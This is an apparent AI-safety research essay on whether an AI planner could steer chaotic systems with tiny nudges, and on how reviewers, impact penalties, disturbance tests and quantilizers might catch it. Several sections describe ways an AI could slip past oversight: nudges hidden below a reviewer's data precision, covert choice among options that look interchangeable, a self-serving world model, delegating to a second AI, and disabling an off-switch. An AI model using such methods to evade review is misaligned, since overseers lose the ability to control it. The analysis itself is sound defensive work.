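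The objection works against the strongest form of the argument, but not against the narrower claim about tone of voice. People build bridges and run companies without ever causing a chosen event months later by changing a stranger's tone. Another difficulty for the post is that altering a chaotic system may take a lot of force. Its example is a double pendulum, which someone can hold upright by vibrating it rapidly. For a single pendulum 20 centimetres long, standard theory requires the pivot to move up and down by 1 centimetre either way at least 32 times a second. This method needs no measurements, but it subjects the pivot to about forty times the acceleration of gravity.

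### Societies, rivals and experiments

The dispute returned with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence but doubts that this would give it so much power. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted from the rules of evolution that peacocks would grow such long tails. The review questions why an AI should then be able to invent new living things quickly and exactly to order. It suggests that probably nobody could fully understand battles, elections or cultures either. It argues that the main obstacle to progress in these areas is the time it takes to run experiments.

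Breeders have nevertheless shaped living things for thousands of years without being able to predict evolution. They choose which animals will reproduce, look at the offspring and choose again. This is a feedback plan in which each round takes a generation. The review's point about experiments is therefore better evidence that control takes time than that it is impossible. An AI could learn faster than a breeder where it can run quick, accurate simulations, but elsewhere it would still have to wait for real experiments.

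Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that societies, markets and ecosystems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can accurately predict what they will do faster than letting them run. An AI that tried to steer civilisation would then face the same uncertainties as human planners. Irreducibility alone doesn't prevent control, because a feedback controller doesn't need to know the whole future. The magnetic ribbon's operators, for example, controlled it for far longer than they could forecast its motion. But they could act on the ribbon at every cycle, and it did not react to their plans.

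People and institutions do react, and Reason also expects other systems to constrain an AI in this way. A nudge to a chaotic system has a large effect later only if nothing interrupts its growth. Suppose a planner changes the state of the doubling map by one part in a million while another controller holds the map on a cycle by correcting it at every step. If the controller's instrument is accurate only to one part in a thousand, it might miss the initial change, but it would still limit the change's growth by removing any deviation large enough to detect. Central banks, courts and safety engineers make similar corrections, some faster than others. A planner that wanted a distant effect would have to find a path that none of them corrected, or keep acting until it overcame their corrections.

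The review in Understanding AI notes that a human chess player who copies the moves of an equally strong program should win about half the games against it. People facing a hostile AI could likewise ask other AI systems for advice, so what matters in a contest is how much better the hostile AI is than its opponents with all their tools. But a commenter on the review pointed out that an AI could be dangerous without predicting the future perfectly, as long as it was much better than people. Limits from chaos apply to both sides, and Heninger's calculation gives no reason to think that humans are already close to them.

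Another argument uses Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts the history of a galactic empire and redirects it with a few small interventions. His method works because the behaviour of very large populations averages out. Some people who doubt that humans could keep an advanced AI under control think the AI would try to steer events as Seldon does, but in a less predictable world. They expect that its models would keep being wrong, small interventions would not keep events on course, and large ones would have unintended effects.

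On the opposing view, an AI would directly run a large network of factories and machines, so it would have much less need to predict people. Defenders of this view point out that chaos has bounds. Nobody can forecast New York's weather for a particular day next month, but engineers can design a building to survive nearly any plausible weather. An AI could build its own systems with similar margins. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the world an AI would control directly, and chaos theory cannot settle that.

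### The planner's argument, premise by premise

Someone who thinks that a capable planner could reach large goals through negligible actions needs all of the following to be true:

1. The world contains systems that magnify small differences.
2. Nudges can steer these systems, as well as disturb them.
3. The planner knows the state of such a system finely enough to choose the right nudge.
4. The planner can observe what happens and correct its course.
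5. Steering the system would serve the planner's goal.

Some systems are sensitive to small perturbations, and the weather is the clearest large example. The evidence that markets and societies are too is much weaker, which matters because many stories about AI depend on steering them.

There is good evidence that nudges can steer some chaotic systems, including laboratory devices, beetle populations kept in bottles, and spacecraft. For large storms, the evidence comes only from simulations, and some of those used nudges that were enormous by human standards.

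A plan that relies on a single, remote nudge fails because the planner would have to know the system's state more precisely than the size of the nudge itself. A more intelligent planner could learn more from the available measurements and build better models from them, but it could not supply measurements that nobody has made. Heninger makes this point about pinball, where the obstacle is microscopic uncertainty about the ball, which more thinking cannot remove.

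Observing and correcting removes much of this burden, and a more capable planner could have an advantage here because it could watch many places at once, respond quickly and learn how a system reacts to its nudges. But it needs continuing access to sensors and to a way of acting on the system, and feedback must arrive before the errors grow too large. Repeated actions also give other people more chances to notice and respond.

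People discuss the link between the system and the planner's goal much less than the other premises. Most successful experiments aimed only to change the system's behavior, for instance to keep a ribbon swaying regularly. Steering would give an AI money, influence or access to computers only if the chosen system reliably affected those things. Otherwise the planner would face a second prediction problem. A planner that could redirect a storm, for example, would still have to predict how governments and companies would respond.

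All five premises must also hold for the same system at the same time. The ribbon is sensitive and controllable, but steering it gives nobody any power. The weather is sensitive and very important, but nobody knows its state well enough to steer it or has shown that they can correct its course. A spacecraft comes closest to satisfying every premise, since its controllers have accurate equations, regular measurements, engines, a destination and permission to steer it.

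### One remote nudge or continuous control

Heninger and Johnson's strongest claim is that no planner can change one small thing now and reliably get a particular result far beyond the predictability horizon. Gwern's is that a planner that keeps observing and acting can control a system whose long-term behaviour it cannot predict. Both claims are right, and much of the disagreement disappears once they are separated. Heninger and Johnson already accept Gwern's claim when they discuss adjusting the weather daily. Heninger goes too far, though, when he infers that planning is impossible because prediction is. The success of feedback also doesn't support the tone-of-voice story, which involves no feedback.

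Feedback can greatly improve a plan's chances even where chaos plays no part. Suppose a plan needs twenty people to act as intended, one after another, and each is 90 per cent likely to do so. If the planner acts only once, the plan succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. If the influence on each person is as subtle as a change of tone, and raises the chance of the intended act to only 55 per cent, the plan succeeds about six times in a million. If the planner can see each result and try up to three times with each person, the first plan succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the second about 15 per cent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that a failed attempt does no harm. In practice, repeated attempts may make people suspicious.

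The remaining dispute is mostly empirical. Nobody knows how much predictable structure in human behaviour is left for a more capable planner to find, or which social systems respond to weak but repeated pushes. Nor has anyone measured how quickly other people and their AI tools would correct those pushes. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that, without evidence on the first question, there is no good reason to assume that little remains to find. This is a fair objection to confident scepticism, but it gives equally little reason to assume that a great deal remains.

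A planner also has good reasons not to rely on chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson suggest that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, because a more predictable world is easier to plan in. They compare this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities are simpler than those that develop without a plan. A government worried about hurricanes can discourage building on exposed coasts without predicting or steering storms. Similarly, an AI that wanted more computing power would usually do better to ask for it, buy it or gain access to an account than to start a chain of events through somebody's tone of voice.

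Small nudges become more attractive when larger actions aren't available. NASA's controllers sent their probe to a comet by way of several lunar flybys because it didn't have enough fuel for a direct route. A planner might similarly turn to small, well-timed actions if its reviewer rejected every large one. It would then face the disadvantages of small actions, including the need for accurate knowledge of the system and repeated access to it.

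## Why a reviewer can misjudge a small action

A planner that works through small actions succeeds only if the reviewer allows them, and reviewers usually allow an action that seems negligible. "Negligible" can mean that the action is physically small, looks ordinary, or has no important effect that the reviewer forecasts. An action can be negligible in one sense but not the others.

A push of 1 metre per second is tiny for a spacecraft, but one day before a flyby of the Moon it turns the outgoing path by about a degree, which puts the craft 17,000 kilometres off its old course after another million kilometres. Anyone who calculates the path can forecast this. Opening the gates of a large dam after heavy rain looks ordinary because the operators do it every wet season, but it can release thousands of tonnes of water a second, and people downstream have to prepare for it. A large, unusual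 action can still leave a forecast unchanged. In the cyclone simulations by Sawada's group, one hour's intervention removed about 290,000 tonnes of water vapour from the air. If someone did this to a real storm, forecasters would not change their forecast for Lisbon on a particular day two months later, because no forecast reaches that far.

A reviewer can fairly easily check how large and how ordinary an action is. But a forecast of its effect depends on the forecaster's model and data, and the reviewer's may be worse than the planner's.

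### Replaying a fixed plan

A reviewer can best judge a plan when it is a fixed list of actions and the planner has handed over its model and data. The reviewer can then run the model with and without the plan and compare the results.

Replaying a plan to check it takes far less work than finding it. In Bollt's example, finding the 131-step path by trying evenly spaced nudges would take around ten billion trials, but checking it takes two runs of 131 steps. Better search methods narrow the gap, but replaying remains much easier, so a reviewer can check plans it could never have devised, with spacecraft routes the clearest example.

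The replay must use the planner's exact numbers. In the doubling map, lowering the starting value from 0.3 to 0.29999971 puts the state near 0.5 at step 20 instead of at 0.8. A reviewer who rounds the starting value to six decimal places gets 0.300000 and sees no effect. The replay must also run long enough. After ten steps the two runs differ by only 0.0003, and a reviewer who stopped there would conclude that the nudge did nothing. The reviewer can use the Lyapunov exponent to calculate how long to continue. A nudge of this size takes about 22 steps to grow to the whole range.

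By that point the two runs differ in almost everything, so a list of differences is of little use, and the reviewer has to look for an outcome that matters. The replay also repeats any error in the planner's model, because it uses that model. It shows what the planner could have expected to happen, which is what a reviewer needs to know about the planner's aim, but the actual outcome may be different.

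### When the reviewer's data are coarser

Suppose the planner in the same example knows the starting value to a few parts in a billion, and the reviewer knows it only to within one part in ten thousand. The nudge is about 0.3 per cent of the reviewer's error. The nudge's effect and the error grow at the same rate, so that proportion stays the same for as long as the reviewer can forecast anything. At step 13 the nudge has shifted the reviewer's forecast by about 0.002 of the range. One step later the reviewer can no longer rule out any state, with or without the nudge.

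The planner forecasts that the nudge will change the state at step 20 from 0.8 to 0.5. The reviewer's forecast for step 20 is "anywhere", with or without the nudge. The reviewer's two forecasts never differ noticeably, before or after the reviewer's horizon. This does not show that the nudge is harmless, because the reviewer's data are too limited to reveal its effect.

This can happen only if the planner has far better information than the reviewer. The nudge must be much larger than the planner's error so that the planner can aim it, and much smaller than the reviewer's error so that the reviewer doesn't see its effect. In the example, the planner's data are about twenty thousand times more precise than the reviewer's. If they were only ten times more precise, a nudge three times as large as the planner's error would be about a third of the reviewer's error. The reviewer would then see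 the forecast shift substantially, and the planner could hardly aim the nudge.

Watching what happens after a nudge does not reveal its effect in a single case either, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. As Lorenz pointed out in his 1972 talk, comparing the weather with the earlier forecast does not help. The forecast could reliably show what would have happened only if small disturbances did not grow, and then the nudge would not have mattered.

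### Judging a rule instead of an action

A reviewer of a feedback plan has no list of actions to replay, and even a complete log of the actions, read one at a time, may not reveal the aim. Suppose a log shows that an operator of the logistic map raised r by 0.0093 for one step. The operator could have been holding the map at its fixed point, with the state 0.001 away from 0.7368, or holding it on the orbit of period two, with the state 0.0003 away from 0.8894.

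The reviewer therefore has to judge the rule over the range of states that may occur, not from a few spot checks. With changes in r limited to 0.0093, the fixed-point rule acts only in a narrow window that the state enters about once in 380 steps, if its values are spread evenly. A reviewer who tries the rule on 20 random states has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it do nothing every time, and would need to try about 1,140 states to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it act at least once. The flour beetle rule likewise added beetles only when a bottle held very few larvae and adults, so someone who tested it on average populations would not have seen it act.

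A reviewer can learn more by letting the rule act repeatedly on a simulated system. Within 1,140 steps, the fixed-point rule would most likely catch the state and then hold it at 0.7368, which would make the rule's purpose obvious. Old records of the system are a poor substitute because the rule changes which states the system visits.

A reviewer can also misjudge an action by forecasting its effects as if the planner would do nothing afterwards. In the earlier example, the first correction brings the logistic map to within 0.0008 of the fixed point. Without further corrections, the deviation grows to a tenth of the map's range in about eight steps, so the forecast shows only a brief pause in the chaos. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, criticise a common way of measuring an AI's side effects because it simulates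 the AI's next action followed by inaction, so an AI that jumps cannot plan its landing. They suggest simulating the AI's current policy instead, meaning its rule for choosing actions.

### Options that look interchangeable

Most plans leave some details open. A reviewer who approves sending a message may not care whether it goes out at nine or ten, whether it comes before or after another task, or which of several polite wordings the planner uses. Each option is acceptable, so the reviewer treats them as equivalent. But the planner still has to pick one, and may have a reason for its choice that the reviewer doesn't know about.

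Suppose a reviewer lets a planner start a task at any minute of an hour, and each starting time has a separate 1 in 20 chance of leading to some later event. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the sixty times leads to the event. A planner that could forecast the result of every starting time could therefore nearly always cause or prevent the event by choosing among the approved times. Without those forecasts, the chance of the event would stay at 1 in 20. Choosing between interchangeable options in this way requires no force, but it requires as much knowledge as any other nudge.

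Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose using this kind of selection to get useful work from an AI that must otherwise have little effect on the world. In one of their examples, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. Without the AI, a random process would have picked the stock, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the best performer. The AI recommends a stock that the random process could easily have picked too, and only makes the best pick likely. A planner whose idea of the best option differs from the reviewer's could use the same mechanism.

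Armstrong and Levinstein also describe an AI that makes breakfast for an easily swayed voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice, and she wins. They argue that the breakfast should not count as a high-impact action, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. This is reasonable if the AI had no idea how the voter would react. But if it knew and preferred Alice, it chose the winner. One election would not show which was the case. Over ten equally close elections, Alice's party would win all ten about once in a thousand times if the AI ignored politics, and every time if it chose each breakfast to make her party win.

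### Why large eventual effects cannot be the alarm

Rejecting any action that could have large effects later would not help a reviewer tell plans apart, because in a world with chaotic weather every action could have such effects. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of attempts to build AIs that change little, gives the example of lifting a finger. The movement eventually alters the weather, which delays somebody's conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born and the future changes from there.

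The problem is worse if the alarm is a penalty that the planner must minimise. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI safety, describes what happens when every action incurs the maximum penalty. Suppose one action is worth 5 points and a gentler one 3. If both lose 100 points, the first still scores 2 more, so the AI behaves as if there were no penalty. If doing nothing is exempt, its score of 0 is the best available, and the AI never does anything.

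Arbital calls a related failure "chaotic permissiveness". If any movement at all rearranges the air over the whole planet, an AI incurs no extra penalty for rearranging it in a way that suits its goal, even by causing a hurricane in a particular place. Testing might not reveal the flaw, because an AI with a simple picture of the world might believe that most of its actions affect only a few things, and the penalty would then work as intended. Once the AI learned that every action affects everything, the penalty would no longer distinguish between actions.

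The penalty therefore has to count only some effects, and Naiff and Goel conclude that it should count the predictable ones. One worry raised on Arbital is that this might permit an AI to release poison as long as it did not know who would fall ill. The objection is less serious if the penalty also covers totals, because the number of people in hospital will predictably rise even if nobody can predict which people the poison will harm.

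### Comparing probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein built their proposal around this distinction. They give the AI the score

U = u − μ · R

where u measures success at the task, R is the AI's impact on the world and μ sets how heavily impact counts. To measure R, they describe the world with a very long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let w be one complete set of values for the list. Then

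R = the largest value, over all w, of | P(w if the AI is on) − P(w if the AI is off) |

The test with the doubling map is simple if the list has one entry: whether the state is in the upper half of the range after thirteen steps. An AI that always adds 1/16,384 to the starting value, without reading it, changes the outcome every time. But the chance of the upper half is 1/2 whether the AI is on or off, so R is zero. An AI that reads the starting value and adds the number only when needed raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, so R is 1/2. R therefore penalises an AI for choosing the outcome but not for merely changing it, which is what a reviewer wants.

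This works because the probabilities describe what someone would expect before the AI has looked at the starting value. If the AI calculates R after looking, it already knows where the state would have gone, so R is 1 whenever its action changes which half the state ends up in, even if the AI has no interest in the result. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limited ability to predict keeps the two probabilities close for effects it causes inadvertently. Lindner and colleagues point out that the better an AI predicts the consequences of its actions, the more of them the penalty covers, and the stronger its reason to do nothing.

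The formula has another weakness when the list is long. Suppose it contains 30 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Every complete set of values has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI fixes one fact, half of these probabilities double and the rest fall to zero, so R is still about one in a billion. The AI could therefore decide an election with almost no penalty. Adding up the sizes of the differences over all sets of values and halving the total avoids this, and gives 1/2 for one fixed fact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their formula might also work, but do not develop one.

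### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what the AI can no longer bring about. The reachability of a state is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the AI needs to get there and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one that the AI can never reach has a reachability of zero. The penalty is

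the average, over all states s, of max( reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s now, 0 )

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing instead of taking its last action. To catch delayed effects, the researchers simulate both states forward with the AI inactive and compare them along the way.

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on small grid worlds. In one, an AI had to move a box to reach its goal, and the shortest path pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay for good. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the AI could return to the baseline, was at its maximum however the AI moved the box, so the AI took the shortest path. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still be moved. The method compares every pair of states and needs a simulator, and they say it is not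 practical in this form for anything more complex than a grid world.

A nudge to a chaotic system gets a very different result. If an AI can observe the doubling map and nudge it by up to one part in a million, it can bring the map from any state to any other in about 20 steps. With γ at 0.99, every state's reachability is therefore at least 0.99^20, or 0.82, and no nudge can incur a penalty above 0.18. If γ is 1, so that only permanent losses count, the penalty is zero whether or not the AI chose the outcome.

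The penalty appears when the outcome is irreversible, but it does not distinguish accident from choice. Suppose a storm would destroy one village if the AI did nothing, and even a trivial action moves the storm so that it destroys another village instead. The formula penalizes the AI for the loss of the second village but gives no credit for the first village's survival, because it replaces every gain with zero. If the simulation runs far enough ahead, an AI that had no idea about the storm gets the same penalty as one that deliberately steered it.

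Lindner and colleagues describe this as a general problem with comparing two individual simulated histories of a chaotic world. They recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea and comparing probabilities, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the AI. In 2021 they knew of no working method that did so.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the AI's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the best total score the AI could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty is

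PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing) |

The AI's reward is its task reward minus λ times this penalty, divided by a scaling factor. Gains in ability count toward the penalty as well as losses. Otherwise an AI could avoid shutdown without being penalized, since staying active improves its prospects on every goal.

In a grid world, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the AI to do its task without the unwanted side effect. One version of the method failed a test in which the AI could disable its own off-switch, because it compared acting with waiting for only one step, and an AI that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next. In the researchers' example, at the setting of γ they used, disabling the switch gets a penalty of 1 under this comparison, but 250 when compared with being shut down. They therefore also simulated inaction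 up to the ninth step.

Small nudges escape the penalty for a similar reason. In the doubling map, an AI that does nothing now can make an equivalent correction at the next step and reach the same state at almost the same time, so its ability to achieve any goal is nearly the same whether it nudges or waits. Comparing the two runs after nine steps of inaction does not help much, because a nudge of one part in a million has by then grown only to about 0.0005. The runs would be far apart after a longer simulation, but an AI that can steer the map could still reach any goal from either.

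The underlying difficulty, according to Naiff and Goel, is that relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the AI itself can do, not what happens to the rest of the world. A powerful enough AI can therefore make large changes without changing its own abilities. They also cite Armstrong's argument that an AI can get around a limit on gaining power by building a second AI, whose abilities the penalty doesn't count, or by persuading a person to act for it.

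### Setting the penalty and trusting the estimate

All of these penalties need a weight. A designer can start with one so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Turner and colleagues found that this seemed to work in their grid worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow, so that lowering the weight by a single step takes the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions. Its method adjusts the weight while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but not on how bad any one outcome can be. In a chaotic system, people may also see the bad outcome without being able to tell that a small action weeks earlier caused it.

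The AI also calculates its impact with its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives it a reason to adjust the model until its plans appear harmless. Arbital describes how an AI that must avoid disturbing the weather could build a system to control it, so that its later actions no longer disturb anything. A reviewer who accepts the AI's estimate of its impact therefore relies on both its forecasts and its honesty in reporting them.

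## Tests and limits a reviewer can apply

Before approving a plan, a reviewer can test how the results change when small details change, rather than rely only on the planner's own estimate of its impact. The reviewer can also limit what the planner can observe and choose.

### Rerunning the plan with small disturbances

A plan that depends on fine tuning fails when small things go wrong. A reviewer who has the planner's model and data can test for this by running the plan many times with random disturbances about as large as the plan's own small actions.

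A plan can use a single nudge of less than one part in a million to land the doubling map in a window of width 0.01 at step 20. Without disturbances, it hits the window every time. If a random number between −2^−20 and 2^−20 is added to the starting value, the disturbance grows to between −1 and 1 by step 20. The state is then equally likely to be anywhere, so the plan hits the window 1 per cent of the time, the same as with no plan. Ten runs are enough to show that the plan fails under this disturbance, because a plan with a 1 per cent chance per run would hit three or more times in only about one in nine thousand sets of ten runs.

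The reviewer can also vary the size of the disturbances. The plan always hits with disturbances of up to 4 parts in a billion, but hits about one time in ten at 50 parts in a billion and about one time in a hundred at 500. It starts to fail when the disturbances reach the precision with which the planner had to know the state, so the reviewer can ask how the planner came to know it that well.

The reviewer must choose which outcomes to check before running the test. Changing a chaotic system's start changes every detail of its later state, so a long enough list of outcomes will always include something that happened only in the undisturbed run. If the list has 200 unrelated outcomes that each have a 1 per cent chance, the plan will produce about two of them by luck. One such outcome is therefore only a reason to ask questions. If three separate plans all produce the same 1 per cent outcome,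 the chance of that happening by luck is one in a million.

Feedback plans pass the test because they correct for the disturbances. The feedback plan for the doubling map steers to the same window using measurements accurate to 0.001. It still always hits when a random disturbance of up to 0.001 follows every correction, and it hits in about four runs out of five when the disturbances are as large as its normal corrections, up to 0.003. To check whether a plan relies on feedback, the reviewer can record the corrections from one run and replay them in another with a slightly different start. A feedback plan's replayed corrections miss, as the replayed nudges did at 23 of 25 settings on the simulated loop of light, because they were chosen from observations of the first run. A thermostat also relies on feedback, so the reviewer still has to ask what outcome the plan is steering toward.

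The test is useless if the reviewer's simulator damps small differences, because the nudge and the disturbance will have no effect, all the runs will agree, and every plan will pass. Some learned weather simulators have this flaw. A reviewer can check for it by starting two runs a tiny distance apart and comparing how fast they separate with the rate in a trusted physical model.

Some legitimate plans fail this test. A spacecraft on the chaotic route to the Moon would miss if it followed a fixed list of burns with random errors as large as the route's corrections, about 110 millimetres per second. Many ordinary plans that involve no chaos also depend on exact details. A payment, for example, fails if one digit of the account number changes. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, which mission designers can easily give because they have declared the destination and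 another team can repeat the calculation.

### Finding the steps that matter most

The disturbance test shows that a plan depends on fine tuning but not which step needs it. Forecasters have a similar problem when they want to know which errors in today's data would harm the forecast most, and they use two methods to solve it.

The adjoint method runs the model forward once, then works backwards from the outcome, multiplying the effects of each step. Bollt's logistic map example is short enough to do by hand. Lowering r from 3.9 to 3.8319 for the first step takes the state from 0.4 to 0.8 in three steps. With r held at 3.9, a small change in the state after step 2 is multiplied by 2.08 by the end, and a change after step 1 by 2.08 × (−3.40), or −7.07. Multiplying these factors by how strongly r affects the state at each step gives the sensitivities. Raising r by 0.01 in step 1 lowers the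 final state by 0.017, but the same change raises it by only 0.0012 in step 2 and 0.0018 in step 3. The reviewer can therefore focus on why the planner chose 3.8319 in step 1 and worry much less about the other two steps.

The ensemble method runs the plan many times with small random changes to every action, then identifies the actions whose changes correlate with changes in the outcome. It needs no special code, and the same runs can be used for any number of outcomes, whereas the adjoint method needs a new backward run for each one. But the ensemble method can miss weak influences, because chance also produces correlations. With 100 runs, an action with no influence will typically show a correlation of about 0.1 with the outcome.

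Hoffman's and Sawada's groups used these methods to weaken simulated storms. A reviewer can use the same calculations to work out where a planner seeking a particular outcome would have hidden a small perturbation.

Both methods work best for small changes within the predictability horizon. In Bollt's example, the sensitivity for step 1 gives a final state of 0.814 instead of the true 0.800, because the map is curved. Over longer periods the error grows, and eventually every early action appears enormously influential. The methods can also miss thresholds. In Granovetter's crowd, the riot stays the same size until the change in a person's threshold is big enough to break the chain.

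When the options are separate, such as sixty possible starting times, the reviewer can run them all. The planner may still invent a plausible reason for its choice. If the reason is weak and another option serves the declared purpose equally well, the reviewer can choose that one instead, with almost no loss.

### Limiting what the system can observe and choose

A reviewer can make steering harder by restricting what the system carrying out the plan can observe. By the data-rate theorem, a controller that observes once every n steps needs at least n · log₂ s bits each time, where s is the growth factor per step. Suppose small differences in a system double every hour, so the controller needs at least one bit per hour. If a sensor gives ten bits per reading, or one part in a thousand, hourly readings supply ten times the minimum. Rounding them to three bits still leaves three times the minimum,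 so limiting precision alone achieves little. Allowing only one ten-bit reading every twelve hours makes control impossible, because the controller would need at least twelve bits per reading.

With coarser sensors, the operator has to make larger corrections. In the doubling map, measurements accurate only to 0.05 can require corrections of 0.15, which a reviewer would notice.

These limits do little harm when the task doesn't need the readings. A system that books freight doesn't need minute-by-minute data on the crowds at a port. But a controller that keeps a power grid stable needs fast, accurate readings, and taking them away would cause the accident the reviewer wants to prevent. The limits don't stop blunt changes or pushes across a threshold, and they fail if the system can get the same information elsewhere, such as from a public website.

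A reviewer can also limit the planner's number of options. If each possible starting time has a 1 per cent chance of leading to some event, a planner with M starting times to choose from can raise the chance to at most M per cent, however much it knows, because it fails when none of them leads to the event. A planner that can foresee the results and start at any minute of an hour succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, if the chances are independent. If the reviewer allows only the four quarter-hours, the planner succeeds less than 4 per cent of the time.

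*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which a co-author of a safety proposal defends it, suggests an extreme version of this limit. If a planner must prove that its solution is correct and that no other is, it can only give that answer or decline to answer, so its choice carries at most one bit. Where that is too strict, a reviewer could limit how much choice the planner has among correct solutions. This is difficult with ordinary text. A message with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 versions, and a planner that could foresee their effects could bring about almost any outcome that would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance. To limit that choice, the reviewer would have to let another system reword the message.

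### Quantilizers

A reviewer can let chance decide among the options instead of reducing their number. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

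Taylor's main result is that no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. Let γ(a) be the probability that ordinary behaviour produces action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer goes down the ranking until the actions it has covered have a total probability of q, and draws one of them in proportion to γ. Each covered action therefore has

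Q(a) = γ(a) / q

and every action further down has Q(a) = 0. The last action covered may be too likely to fit, in which case only part of its probability counts and Q(a) is smaller than γ(a)/q. If several actions tie for last place, a formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ, so none of them exceeds γ(a)/q either. Now let P(E | a) be the chance that an outcome E follows action a. Then

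P(E with the quantilizer) = Σ Q(a) · P(E | a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · P(E | a)

The last sum is the chance of E under ordinary behaviour, which proves the bound. The argument works for any state of the system, so it still holds if the planner knows the state exactly.

Suppose that ordinary behaviour adds a random nudge between −2^−20 and 2^−20 to the doubling map, and 1 per cent of these nudges lead to the window of width 0.01 at step 20. A planner that knows the state well enough can hit the window every time. If it must act as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, it draws at random from the best tenth of the nudges. Only a tenth of those lead to the window, so it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. With q = 0.5 it succeeds 2 per cent of the time. With q = 0.01 it draws only from successful nudges, so it hits the window every time, as it would without the safeguard.

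The proof doesn't depend on why the planner ranked the actions as it did, so the bound also covers a planner that secretly ranks them to reach a different goal. The reviewer doesn't need to know that goal, but must make the random draw independently and trust the distribution of ordinary actions. The method gives the best actions as much probability as the bound allows, so it loses as little performance as possible.

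The bound applies to each decision separately, so it can weaken over a long series of decisions. With q = 0.5, ten decisions can make an outcome up to 1,024 times as likely. To hold the doubling map near a cycle, the planner must act at every step. If the starting state is uniformly distributed over a small window around the cycle, nudges that ignore the state keep it there for n steps with probability at most 1/2^n. A quantilizer at each step can multiply that probability by up to (1/q)^n, so any q above 0.5 rules out reliable control, but a q of 0.5 or less does not. This threshold matches the data-rate theorem's minimum of one bit per step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends Taylor's method to whole sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate the resulting strategy.

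The choice of ordinary actions is harder to get right. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe, but also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If people already cause some disaster once in a thousand tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause it once in ten. Ordinary behaviour may also look harmless on average because large unmeasured benefits offset large unmeasured harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the performance guarantee fails if unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large, and that only imitating ordinary behaviour is then guaranteed to do no worse than ordinary behaviour.

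Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which a program could earn a high score in a way the designer did not want. In a pinball game, for example, it could trap the ball between two bumpers by nudging the table repeatedly. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, and in all three tasks they did better than programs trained only to maximise the score. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in a hopping task, clearly beat imitation of the recordings. In the other two tasks, including pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

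Quantilizers also rule out useful plans that ordinary behaviour would almost never produce. If ordinary behaviour means picking at random among the ten billion or so nudges in Bollt's example of a 131-step path, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would find the path at most about once in a billion tries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this kind of limit as unlikely to be worth its drawbacks as a safeguard, because it restricts how a system makes and carries out all its plans. A reviewer could reduce these drawbacks by choosing at random only among options that already seem equivalent, such as starting times or wordings.

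*Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes a practical approximation in which the planner draws N ordinary actions and chooses one of the best, without needing explicit probabilities. If it always takes the single best, any outcome becomes at most N times as likely as with one draw. With ten draws, the planner would hit the 1 per cent window just under 10 per cent of the time.

### Approving a plan in stages

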